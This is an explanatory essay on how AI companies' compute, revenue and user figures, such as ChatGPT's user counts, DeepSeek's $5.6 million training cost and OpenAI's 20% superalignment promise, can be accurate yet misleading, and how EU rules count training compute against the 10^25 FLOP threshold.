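# How AI companies' compute and user figures can be accurate and still mislead

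## How can a true figure about an AI company mislead?

AI companies publish figures for how much computing went into making a model and how many people use their products. Lawmakers base legal duties on these figures, investors use them to value companies, and researchers who worry about a few firms gaining too much power use them to judge how far that has gone. Each company has to decide what to include in a figure and how to estimate anything it didn't measure directly, and those decisions can make a correct figure misleading.

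### Computing, training and legal thresholds

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. A job's compute is the total number of FLOP it takes, and a chip's speed is the number it performs per second, written FLOP/s. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares compute to the distance a car travels. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip that performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 of these chips a week.

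Developers use compute on a model in two stages, training and inference. During training, computers adjust the very large set of numbers that makes up the model while working through data. Most of this has traditionally happened in pre-training, on a huge and general body of data, followed by fine-tuning on a smaller, more specific set. Inference is the stage when the model is in service and uses compute to produce each answer. A single answer needs far less compute than a training run, but over hundreds of millions of users, inference can use several orders of magnitude more compute than training, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

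A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law imposes duties. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, work to reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter. They concede that compute is a crude proxy for danger, but argue that a developer can estimate it before training starts and that it identifies the models that deserve a closer look. *Beyond Training* (2026), a comparison of existing threshold regimes, found that all of them base duties on training compute and none on inference compute. A developer's legal duties can therefore depend on whether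 an operation counts as training.

### Active users

A company counts someone as an active user if they did a specified thing with its service within a specified period. The length of the period alone can change the figure a lot. Someone who opens a chatbot once in June is counted in the monthly figure for June but in only one of that month's weekly figures, so a service's monthly figure is normally higher than its weekly one.

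OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, switched between weekly and monthly user counts in 2026. It had 900 million weekly users in late February. In June it reported one billion monthly users (Mediasat, *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents*, 2026). On 30 July, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) cited internal data that put ChatGPT just short of a billion weekly users. The next day the company announced "more than one billion active users". The sentence quoted in *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) gave no time period, and the figure covered all of OpenAI's products, including its programming tool Codex. OpenAI later said ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users in August, and by late September the company was citing 1.2 billion.

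All of these numbers may be right. But a reader who compared June's billion with February's 900 million would see growth of about 11% in four months, even though the switch from weekly to monthly counts could account for all of it.

### The parts of a figure

Each of these figures has three parts: the thing measured, the reporting boundary (what the figure includes and leaves out), and the method of estimating. Headlines usually give only the thing measured. The company has to choose the other two.

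There is no settled rule for what training compute includes. Estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run and leave out earlier test runs and later fine-tuning, whereas the EU AI Act's explanatory text also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training data that a model produces). The figure also depends on how it is calculated. If a developer runs 100,000 A100 chips for a week, multiplying by the chips' rated speed gives 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly double the EU threshold. But if the chips spent much of the week waiting for data and averaged 40% of their rated speed, they actually performed about 7.5 × 10^24 operations, which is under the threshold. The lower figure is the better estimate if the developer measured that 40% carefully, but an outsider who sees only the result can't tell whether it did.

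Heim and Koessler think the details of how training compute is measured are not critical, because it has been growing about fourfold a year, so an error of a factor of two amounts to six months of progress. That is a good argument for someone charting the whole industry, but a weak one for a regulator deciding whether a particular model has crossed a compute threshold. They agree that it matters which stages of training are counted. They would count only pre-training, partly because developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly and measuring compute again each time would be impractical.

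User figures can also mislead because of whom they include and how companies count them. Google's billion monthly users for its Gemini assistant covers people who open the app, according to Dutchcowboys' *Gemini heeft meer dan 1 miljard gebruikers*. It leaves out people who use the AI mode in Google's search engine or the Gemini features inside Gmail and Docs. Companies also count accounts and browsers because they cannot observe people directly. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points to a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI researchers and academics, which counted signed-in users by login and everyone else by cookie, a small file that a website stores in the browser. Someone with two accounts therefore counts twice, as does someone who clears their cookies and comes back. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way, and Radar Digital found no proof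 that the company had manipulated its totals.

### False figures, half-truths, narrow definitions and ambiguity

Readers can form a wrong belief about a company in four distinct ways, and the blame falls differently in each.

A false figure is wrong by the company's own definition. If a firm publishes 800 million weekly users when its records show 600 million, an auditor with access to the records could show that the figure is false.

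A half-truth is a true statement that misleads because of what it leaves out, and courts have had to decide when an omission is serious enough to matter. OpenAI's July announcement of a billion users is a borderline case. If the billion was a monthly count, readers who remembered the weekly figure from February would have thought ChatGPT had reached a billion weekly users when it had not quite done so. If it was a weekly count across all the company's products, failing to say it was weekly did little harm.

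A true figure can mislead when a company openly states a narrow definition but others repeat the number without it. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a training cost with a list of what it excluded, and much of the coverage left out the list. Most of the fault in such cases lies with whoever repeated the number. The line between this and a half-truth is blurry, though, because a company that buries the definition in an appendix has also disclosed it, in a sense.

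A true figure can also mislead when the thing it measures has no settled meaning. In autumn 2026 an OpenAI product lead claimed that ChatGPT handled about one search-like query for every five on Google, but there is no agreed definition of a search inside a conversation. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* relays reports that OpenAI counted every question that set off a web search, rather than every conversation. The marketing-data firm Ahrefs had earlier put the ratio at about 12%, using data from mid-2025 and counting only the kinds of things people traditionally looked up. Neither way of counting is the correct one. OpenAI also gave no source, period or region for its Google number, a separate problem that it could have fixed with one more sentence.

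### Research on misleading with true statements

Psychologists call it paltering when someone deliberately uses true statements to create a false impression. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) distinguish it from stating a falsehood and from failing to correct one that someone else believes. In one of their examples, a seller whose sales have grown for ten years expects them to be flat next year. When a customer asks about next year, the seller mentions the ten years of growth. A company could do the same on a call with investors.

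"Artful Paltering" reports two pilot studies and six experiments, all about negotiation. In one, 80 students each played the owner of a plot of land facing a buyer who was secretly working with the experimenters. The land was worth more than $60 million for commercial development and at most $44 million for ordinary housing. When the owner asked about the plans for the site, the buyer admitted to a commercial project, lied, or paltered (misled with a true statement) by remarking that the firm had only ever built housing. Afterwards, 92% of the owners who heard the truth believed the project was commercial, compared with 8% of those who heard the palter and 3% of those who heard the lie. The lowest price the owners would accept averaged $53.6 million after the truth, $46.5 million after the palter and $45.2 million after the lie, and the last two do not differ significantly.

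People also find paltering, which means misleading with true statements, easier than lying. In an online experiment, 550 participants imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start. Telling the buyer the truth gave a 30% chance of a sale. One group could lie instead for an 80% chance, and 55% did, while another group could palter for only a 60% chance, and 71% did. In a further experiment, 98 pairs bargained by online chat. Buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, but the sellers rated it at 2.8 once they knew the facts. When they reached a deal, the palterers earned 16% more than buyers told to be honest, but they failed to reach one more often (15% against 2%), which cancelled the gain on average.

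One result in the paper, a survey of executives, needs more caution. Of 184 executives on a Harvard negotiation course, 52% admitted to paltering in some or most of their negotiations, and 21% to outright lying. A Harvard investigation later concluded that Francesca Gino, one of the co-authors, had committed research misconduct in other papers, which Gino denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, where the paper's authors record who handled which data, three of them say that Gino helped collect the data for the executive survey but not for any of the other studies. The fourth did not know. Rogers has posted the survey data for others to check.

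It is uncertain how much of this carries over to company figures. The experimenters wrote the misleading lines themselves and always revealed the deception at the end, whereas journalists shorten published figures and pass them on to millions of people, and often nobody reveals any deception. Rogers and colleagues note that palterers outside the laboratory can choose moments when detection is unlikely, so the tactic may benefit them more there. The gap in self-judgment seems the most useful finding here. An executive who picks a flattering boundary for a figure may sincerely feel honest because every word was true. In the last experiment, participants judged their own paltering more harshly when it answered a direct question than when they had volunteered it. If that holds for companies, trimming an answer to a regulator should look worse than trimming a press release, even to the people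 doing it.

### Two opposite incentives

A company near a legal compute threshold has reason to want a low figure, because crossing the threshold brings evaluations, notifications and scrutiny. Heim and Koessler list resistance to evasion among the strengths of compute thresholds, because a developer who uses less compute will generally get a less capable, and so less risky, model. But a developer can also lower the figure by attributing less compute to the model, without changing the model itself. Heim and Koessler also expected that outsiders such as cloud providers could verify the totals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which reviewed the existing regimes, found that none had an independent technical way to check that reported compute is accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant run.

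AI companies have an incentive to present high figures to investors, customers and the public. OpenAI cited its 1.2 billion weekly users in material for advertisers, but Radar Digital notes that ads run only on the Free and Go plans, so the audience an advertiser can buy is smaller. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed about 40 million customers when it listed on the stock market in November 2026, without separating consumers from businesses. The same company may want a high user count for advertisers and a low one for EU regulators, because the EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on services with very many users.

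An incentive is not evidence that a company acted on it. Google counted narrowly for Gemini, which made its public number smaller than it could have been. Dutchcowboys guesses that the company simply dislikes releasing data about its search engine.

### When two companies count differently

People who watch for concentrated power look at each company's share of the world's computing and of users, and at which firms have crossed a legal threshold that brings government scrutiny. Shares only make sense if everyone counts in the same unit. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users make up 55% of the total when added to the Gemini app's one billion monthly users, but that percentage is meaningless because the two counts cover different periods. Over the same period, ChatGPT's lead over the Gemini app would be larger, since ChatGPT's monthly count must be at least 1.2 billion and Gemini's weekly count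 can be at most one billion. A count of everyone Google's AI reaches would also include users of Search and Gmail, which would shift the comparison toward Google by an unknown amount.

Published market shares have the same weakness. In June, Hale (2026) published *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*. For October, the analytics firm Similarweb gave ChatGPT 55.7% of web traffic to generative AI services. Together, the figures suggest a recovery, but only if both measured the same thing, and a share of website visits differs from a share of users.

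Revenue figures can mislead even when companies follow formal accounting rules. When a customer buys a dollar's worth of a model through a cloud company, OpenAI records its own 20-cent cut and Anthropic records the whole dollar, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI’s revenue, but hasn’t yet eclipsed it*. That difference was worth up to $8 billion a year, more than the $6 billion gap between the companies in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, which put OpenAI at $25 billion and Anthropic at $19 billion. Both were following US accounting rules. By autumn, several outlets had put OpenAI's annualised revenue at nearly $70 billion, while documents shared with investors showed almost $50 billion. Mint's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate is $20 billion lower than reported* traces most of the discrepancy to an attempt to make OpenAI's sales comparable with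 Anthropic's, which produced an adjusted figure that circulated as if it were the ordinary one.

The damage is harder to see when a compute figure determines whether a model crosses a legal threshold. Suppose two developers train models in the same way, but one counts the compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data while the other reports only the final pre-training run. If the first total is just above a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the second is just below it, the regulator will examine the first model and receive no notice of the second.

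## Which computing work can be left out of a training figure?

A developer that reports only its final pre-training run may be leaving out most of the computing it did. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs of released models made up 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. OpenAI's total was about $5 billion in 2024. The two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, spent $216 million and $141 million over roughly comparable periods, so the pattern holds for companies of very different sizes.

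These estimates are rough. Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed their total spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs. MiniMax's Hailuo 02 video model could have cost between $5 million and $51 million, and without the Hailuo models the company's share drops to about 12%. Z.ai's disclosed total covers fees to outside providers but omits computers it owns, so its true share may be lower. All three shares are also measured in dollars, and because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, final runs probably make up a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

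A company's own use of the word "training" doesn't make clear which work a figure covers either. Epoch AI, the research group that published Denain and Wu's work, took its OpenAI figures from press reports of investor documents. Those reports listed $3 billion for training in 2024, about six times what Epoch AI attributes to final runs, but outsiders don't know how OpenAI separated training from research. The final-run figure can also fall while a company's total computing grows. GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, according to a later Epoch AI analysis, while data centre construction continued.

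### Experiments and synthetic data

Before a large run, developers train many smaller models to try out ideas, then somewhat larger ones to check that the ideas still work at scale. Epoch AI cites this checking as a main reason most compute spending at AI labs goes to experiments. The same happens in small projects. *DeepLoop* (2026), a paper on models that pass data through the same layers several times, lists about 3,700 chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) for its main reported experiments and about 7,000 for variants and tests that the researchers did not report. The main experiments used roughly a third of the total.

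Firms have a good argument for leaving experiments out. One experiment can inform a dozen models, and any rule for dividing its compute among them would be arbitrary. Denain and Wu also point out that a competitor who finds out what works could repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost, and the final-run figure roughly measures that smaller cost. But Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that developers will move work into whatever category a rule exempts. They want to count everything a developer spends on making a model, though they concede that basic research is a grey area. The argument for exclusion seems strong for research that many models share, but weak for scaled-down rehearsals of one model, which the developer runs only to prepare for that model.

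Synthetic data takes compute because an existing model has to write it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows that DeepSeek used 5,000 chip-hours to create data sets for R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. That was about 3% of the compute DeepSeek published for R1. The main data set had about 805,000 examples. The developers had a model answer each reasoning question several times and kept only the correct answers, so the discarded answers took compute too. A firm might leave such work out because the model writing the data isn't learning at the time, or because the firm bought the data and doesn't know what went into it.

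Casper and colleagues would let developers estimate the compute used to produce data they buy, and would exempt free data and models. Nobody can reliably trace how much compute went into a free data set, and anyone else can use it. They suggest that the exemption not cover resources the same developer released shortly before starting work, perhaps within six months. Otherwise, a company could publish a half-finished model, download it again and count its compute as zero.

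No reporting rule can capture the compute behind some synthetic data. DeepSeek did not deliberately use synthetic data to pre-train V3-Base, the model underneath R1. But its web crawl picked up many pages containing answers that OpenAI's models had written, and DeepSeek acknowledges that V3-Base may have learned from them. OpenAI paid for the compute that generated those answers, and DeepSeek had no way to measure it.

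### The main run and abandoned runs

In the main pre-training run, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, or token, and the chips adjust its parameters after each batch. DeepSeek trained V3 this way on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for just under two months. The run took 2.664 million chip-hours, 96% of the total published in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

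Every reported figure includes the main run, so the disagreements are about which operations in that run to count and whether to include further training. Casper and colleagues would count everything the hardware did, including operations that the result doesn't strictly need, such as multiplying by zero or recomputing a value to avoid storing it. DeepSeek used 119,000 chip-hours, about 4% of V3's total, on further training that let the model handle longer documents. It listed this work in its own column of the cost table, but a developer that reported "pre-training compute" could truthfully leave it out.

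Some training runs never lead to a release. A run can crash, or the model's error rate can rise so much that engineers go back to an earlier saved copy. DeepSeek had no such trouble with V3. Other developers may train several candidate models and release the best. Denain and Wu list unreleased models among the things that use up the rest of the research budget, but give no separate figure for them.

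The argument for excluding work lost to crashes is that it contributed nothing to the released model. Counting it would make a company with unreliable hardware look as if it had built a more powerful system. This argument doesn't apply to candidate models that the developer trained and then rejected. Suppose a company trains four models with 5 × 10^24 FLOP each and releases the strongest. It could report 5 × 10^24 or 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The three rejected models contributed something, because the best of four is better on average than a single model. Casper and colleagues would count them, but the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, would leave out discarded branches.

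### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning uses the same mathematical operations as pre-training. The best reason to leave it out of a training figure is that it usually adapts a model to a task without making it much more capable in general. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examined three families of fine-tuned models, and in each the fine-tuning took less than 10% of the original training compute. But the paper estimated that the gain in performance, around 2%, becomes statistically significant when fine-tuning reaches about 14% of the original compute. It recommended that the US count fine-tuning that exceeds 15%.

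A cut-off like that would have to add successive rounds together, or a developer could stop at 14% each time. A developer could also label more pre-training as fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer whose model sits just below a legal threshold. Instead of training a bigger one from scratch, the developer "fine-tunes" the existing model on general-purpose data.

Leaving work out could matter most in reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer that scored well. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, for 10,400 steps, and at each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. It wrote about 5.3 million answers in total, each of which could be tens of thousands of tokens long, and the process took 101,000 chip-hours.

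Denain and Wu describe reinforcement learning as inference-heavy, since so much of it consists of the model writing answers. A firm could therefore count only the step that updates the model as training and call the rest inference. This is hard to defend, because those 5.3 million answers were produced only to train the model, and the update step would have nothing to train on without them. The firm's best argument is that the chips do the same work when they serve customers, and that some developers may not log the two separately.

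Reinforcement learning's share of training compute has grown. Everything DeepSeek did to V3 after pre-training and the long-document stage took 5,000 chip-hours, about 0.2% of the total. A month after releasing V3, it released R1, whose two main rounds of reinforcement learning took 142,000 chip-hours, about 5% of the hours V3-Base had needed. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, from late 2024 and early 2025, Epoch AI assumed that reinforcement learning took between 1% and 30% of the compute used for the underlying model. A model pre-trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would reach 1.04 × 10^25 at 30%, above the EU threshold, but would stay well below it at 1%. The share may well be larger in newer models than in any of these.

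Reinforcement learning's share of compute also depends on the unit. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15–35% of their rated speed in pre-training but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning, and an appendix to the same piece uses a lower range, 1–10%. At the midpoints of the first two ranges, R1's 5% of chip-hours becomes about 2.5% of FLOP. A developer can therefore accurately report FLOP to make its reinforcement learning look small, or chip-hours or dollars to make it look large.

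### Teacher models and reward models

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. DeepSeek used R1's data to train six smaller models with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. It started from open models in Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families and went through the 800,000 examples only two or three times. DeepSeek itself must have used very little compute on each student compared with what went into R1.

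Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing a trained model in ways like this can cut the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. A student trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP might then match a model trained from scratch with 2 × 10^25, and only the second would exceed the EU's threshold. Casper and colleagues would add the teacher's compute to the student's. The objection is that this counts the same compute more than once. If DeepSeek added R1's compute to each of the six students, the same operations would appear seven times across its models. That would inflate an estimate of the company's total compute, but it does no harm when judging how capable one student might be.

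A reward model scores answers when no simple check can. DeepSeek trained one for helpfulness, with the same architecture as R1, on 66,000 pairs of answers that V3 had judged four times each. It trained another for safety on 106,000 labelled examples. DeepSeek didn't use reward models for R1's reasoning tasks, partly because retraining them takes substantial compute, but its cost table for R1 has no line for them. The 41,000 chip-hours listed for R1 match 512 chips running for 80 hours, which is how DeepSeek describes the training of R1 itself, so the figure probably leaves out the reward models' training. A firm could reply that a reward model is a tool it uses for several models and never releases.

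### Evaluation and safety work

Evaluation means running a model on tests, such as exam questions, programming tasks or attempts to make it misbehave. Testing doesn't change the model, so firms can count it as inference. Denain and Wu note that companies rarely disclose how they divide up their compute, so the amount used for evaluation is mostly unknown. The best reason to exclude it from a training figure is that a developer close to a regulatory threshold shouldn't have to choose between testing its model more thoroughly and avoiding extra regulation. Casper and colleagues accept this argument for tests of dangerous abilities, but not for the ordinary cycle of training a model, testing it and training it again, because those tests guide the training.

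One proposed exemption covers work that a developer does only to reduce risks to society and that doesn't make the model more capable. Examples are removing child abuse images from training data and teaching a model to refuse criminal requests. The developer would have to justify each exemption in a report that an auditor could check, since companies have an incentive to label ordinary work as safety work.

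Leaving safety training out of the figure would be awkward in practice for a model like R1. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning data included 12,000 questions about avoiding harm and 66,000 meant to make the model more helpful, and the final round of training used both kinds together, so there was no separate safety run to exempt. An accountant could assign about 15% of that part of the training to safety, based on the number of questions, but nothing in the training corresponds to that number.

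Monitoring is a newer kind of safety work, and it may use a lot of compute. OpenAI paused some training in August 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards, and *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported the company's estimate of the overhead. According to The Rundown AI, the figure was 20% of the inference compute that OpenAI was monitoring, which the headline omits, and it varied a lot between workloads.

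Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train a model and another 1.8 × 10^24 to generate answers in reinforcement learning. The total, 9.8 × 10^24, is just under the EU threshold of 10^25. If the developer also monitors those answers at a 20% overhead and has to count the monitoring, the total rises to about 1.02 × 10^25, and the developer takes on new legal duties because it added a safeguard. Monitoring seems to have the strongest case for exclusion of anything on the list, provided the developer reports the excluded amount separately.

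### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours for training V3. The company multiplied this by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million, so the dollar amount is not a record of what it paid. At the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu use, the same chip-hours would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

Right after giving the $5.6 million total in its report's introduction, DeepSeek wrote that it covered only the official training of V3 and excluded earlier research and small-scale experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. Many readers left out that qualification when they repeated the figure. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats the $5.6 million and calls it one-fiftieth of the cost of comparable models, which implies that rivals spent about $280 million each. If the larger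 number includes experiments, or anything else that DeepSeek left out, part of the fifty-fold gap comes from counting different work rather than from efficiency.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) makes a better comparison by using chip-hours for both models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on Nvidia's faster H100 chips, about eleven times the total for DeepSeek's V3. But the paper also cites V3 as evidence that export controls on chips can't fully stop a country from building models close to the frontier. A company that can't buy enough chips is short of them for experiments as well as for the final run. That argument therefore depends on the computing DeepSeek left out, so the $5.6 million figure can't support it. The paper does mention that some people doubted the training figures.

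Casper and colleagues fault DeepSeek for accounting they call myopic, because V3 learned from R1 by distillation but the total left out the cost of training R1. They conclude that V3 cost much more than $6 million.

DeepSeek's papers support the first part of this claim. DeepSeek wrote in the V3 report that it had distilled reasoning ability from one of the "R1 series" models during the last stage of training, and that this notably improved V3's reasoning. But the conclusion about cost doesn't follow, because DeepSeek trained both R1-Zero and R1 on top of V3-Base, and V3's published total already includes V3-Base's pre-training. The only extra cost is that of turning V3-Base into the teacher.

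The teacher also probably wasn't the R1 that DeepSeek released in January 2025. That model seems to have come after V3, because DeepSeek used V3 to tidy up R1's early training examples and reused some of V3's fine-tuning data. The teacher was more likely R1-Zero or some earlier member of the series. If it was R1-Zero, training it took 101,000 chip-hours and cost $202,000, less than 4% of V3's total. Casper and colleagues couldn't have known this when they wrote, because DeepSeek published R1's costs only in a later version of its paper. They may still be right that teachers should count, but V3 isn't a good example unless its teacher was a different model that was expensive to train.

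The experiments are the larger omission, and neither paper gives their cost. For R1, DeepSeek mentions preparatory trials with a 30-billion-parameter model on a different chip, Nvidia's A100, but doesn't say how many hours they took. If DeepSeek's final runs made up the same share of its research compute as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, V3's $5.6 million would imply a total of between $25 million and $58 million. This extrapolation is crude because the percentages from that study cover all the models a company released over about a year, whereas V3 is a single model, and DeepSeek may well run its research differently.

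| What the figure includes | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1, as published | 147,000 | $0.29 million |
| V3, as published | 2,788,000 | $5.58 million |
| V3, plus R1-Zero as its teacher | 2,889,000 | $5.78 million |
| R1, plus the training of V3-Base | 2,930,000 | $5.86 million |
| V3, plus experiments at the shares Denain and Wu found | not known | $25–58 million |

Readers who repeated the V3 figure without the exclusion deserve most of the blame, but DeepSeek deserves some too. The report's abstract gives 2.788 million chip-hours for V3's "full training" without mentioning any exclusion, and many people read only the abstract.

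The R1 figure is worse. DeepSeek's table of R1's training costs gives a total of $294,000, which leaves out V3-Base, the source of about 95% of the chip-hours needed to arrive at R1. The paragraph introducing the table doesn't mention this, though a careful reader can work it out because DeepSeek explains elsewhere in the paper that R1 starts from V3-Base. The total is accurate as the cost of turning V3-Base into R1, but very misleading as the cost of R1.

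### OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI's best-known promise about compute was also a percentage, and most of the confusion came from what it was a percentage of. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and said the company would dedicate "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

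Taken literally, OpenAI's promise covered a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years, but many people took it to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's compute. The South China Morning Post described it as 20% of the compute power that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which would include compute secured after the announcement. Within about a day of the announcement, Jan Leike, who co-led the team, left out "secured to date" when he wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

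The gap between the two readings has since grown very large. OpenAI didn't say how much compute it had secured. If it was worth $5 billion, about what the company spent on research and development compute in all of 2024, a fifth would be $1 billion, or $250 million a year for four years. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. The literal promise would then come to 0.5% of this year's compute spending, while a fifth of the total would be $10 billion.

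Even the team didn't know how to interpret the promise. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source who said that OpenAI never set clear metrics for it. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years and most of the compute in the last. By May 2024 OpenAI had disbanded the team, after less than a year. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. In April 2026 the New Yorker put the team's share at about 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. The age of the chips matters because a fifth of the chips provides less than a fifth of the computing power if they are the slowest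 ones.

In the summer of 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would keep the promise. In their letter, which Senator Schatz's office published, they referred to 20% of the company's "computing resources" and left out the date. OpenAI replied that it would uphold the commitment over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). It still referred to compute it "had secured", but described the purpose as AI safety in general and said the promise had always covered safety work across the company, not only one team.

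That is partly fair, because OpenAI had written in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute. But in the same announcement, it said the new effort came on top of its existing work on making current models such as ChatGPT safe. If that existing work now counts towards the 20%, OpenAI can get much of the way there by relabelling it. The promise therefore became easier to meet because OpenAI's growth made it smaller relative to the company's total compute, and because OpenAI widened what counted towards it.

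None of this proves that OpenAI broke its promise, because the four years run until July 2027 and the announcement set no schedule. The company could in theory deliver most of the compute in the final months. But Kahn's sources describe something very different from what most people understood in 2023, and probably from what the researchers who joined the team expected. To check the literal promise next summer, an outsider would need to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and which projects it counts as safety work, and the announcement specified neither.

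## How do the rules count training compute, and how far apart are their answers?

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets out which computing work a developer has to include in a model's training compute, so it largely determines whether the model crosses the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means, but the Commission intends to base its enforcement on them. Other bodies have written different rules, and the same training project can be above 10^25 FLOP under one set of rules and below it under another.

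An invented model helps show the differences. Its developer uses 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 1.2 × 10^24 for post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning). A larger teacher model, which took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, generates synthetic data for it. This takes 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer keeps one sample in ten and publishes none of the data. The developer also abandons one training run after 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

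### Two ways to estimate the figure

The Commission lets developers estimate compute from the chips they used or from the model's design. The chip-based formula is C = N · L · H · U, where N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H their rated speed in FLOP/s and U the share of that speed they reached. An Nvidia H100 chip has a rated speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so if the developer pre-trained the invented model on 4,096 of them for 60 days at 40% of that speed, the formula gives 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

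The design-based formula counts the operations that training requires. For each token, the chips run a forward pass through the model to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). They then run a backward pass to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about four. The total compute is therefore C ≈ 6PD, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With 200 billion parameters and 7 trillion tokens, the result is again 8.4 × 10^24 operations.

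Real estimates seldom agree this well. In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods across 23 pairs of estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The hardest input to pin down is probably U, which the study puts between 20% and 60% for most language models. The Commission's own worked examples assume 50%, which would bring the invented pre-training run to 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, over the threshold without any change to the model. The word "utilisation" can also confuse people, because monitoring software often uses it for the share of time a chip is busy, which can be close to 100% while the chip runs far below its rated speed.

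The 6PD shortcut overstates training compute if it counts all the parameters of a model that uses only some of them for each token. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. The shortcut gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP with the first number and 3.3 × 10^24, the sensible estimate, with the second. The Commission allows the shortcut only for certain models that use all their parameters for every token, and developers of other models have to count operations more directly.

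Erben and colleagues wanted developers to report both estimates, so that a large gap between them would prompt questions. They also wanted regulators to use an average. Their main text specifies the geometric mean, but their annex specifies the harmonic mean. For estimates of 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25, the geometric mean is just above 10^25 and the harmonic mean is just below it. The Commission didn't adopt this proposal. A developer can pick either method, and if the two results fall on opposite sides of the threshold, it can report the lower one as long as it believes that one is accurate.

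### What a developer counts under the EU guidelines

The Commission's general rule is that a developer should count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. For private synthetic data, this includes the compute used to generate samples that the developer threw away. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100, because it couldn't have picked the best 10 otherwise. A developer that builds a model by averaging existing models' parameters or using them as a starting point also has to count the compute that went into those models.

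The developer may leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, to run tests that only diagnose the model, and to run experiments whose only benefit is what its staff learn. It may also leave out the compute used to train teacher models and auxiliary models, such as reward models, and to repeat operations in order to save memory.

The invented model's total is therefore (8.4 + 1.2 + 3.0) × 10^24 = 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP. The abandoned run and the teacher's training do not count toward it. The developer has to make this estimate before the main pre-training run starts and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. If the first estimate is below the threshold, the developer has to keep tracking compute for as long as it develops the model.

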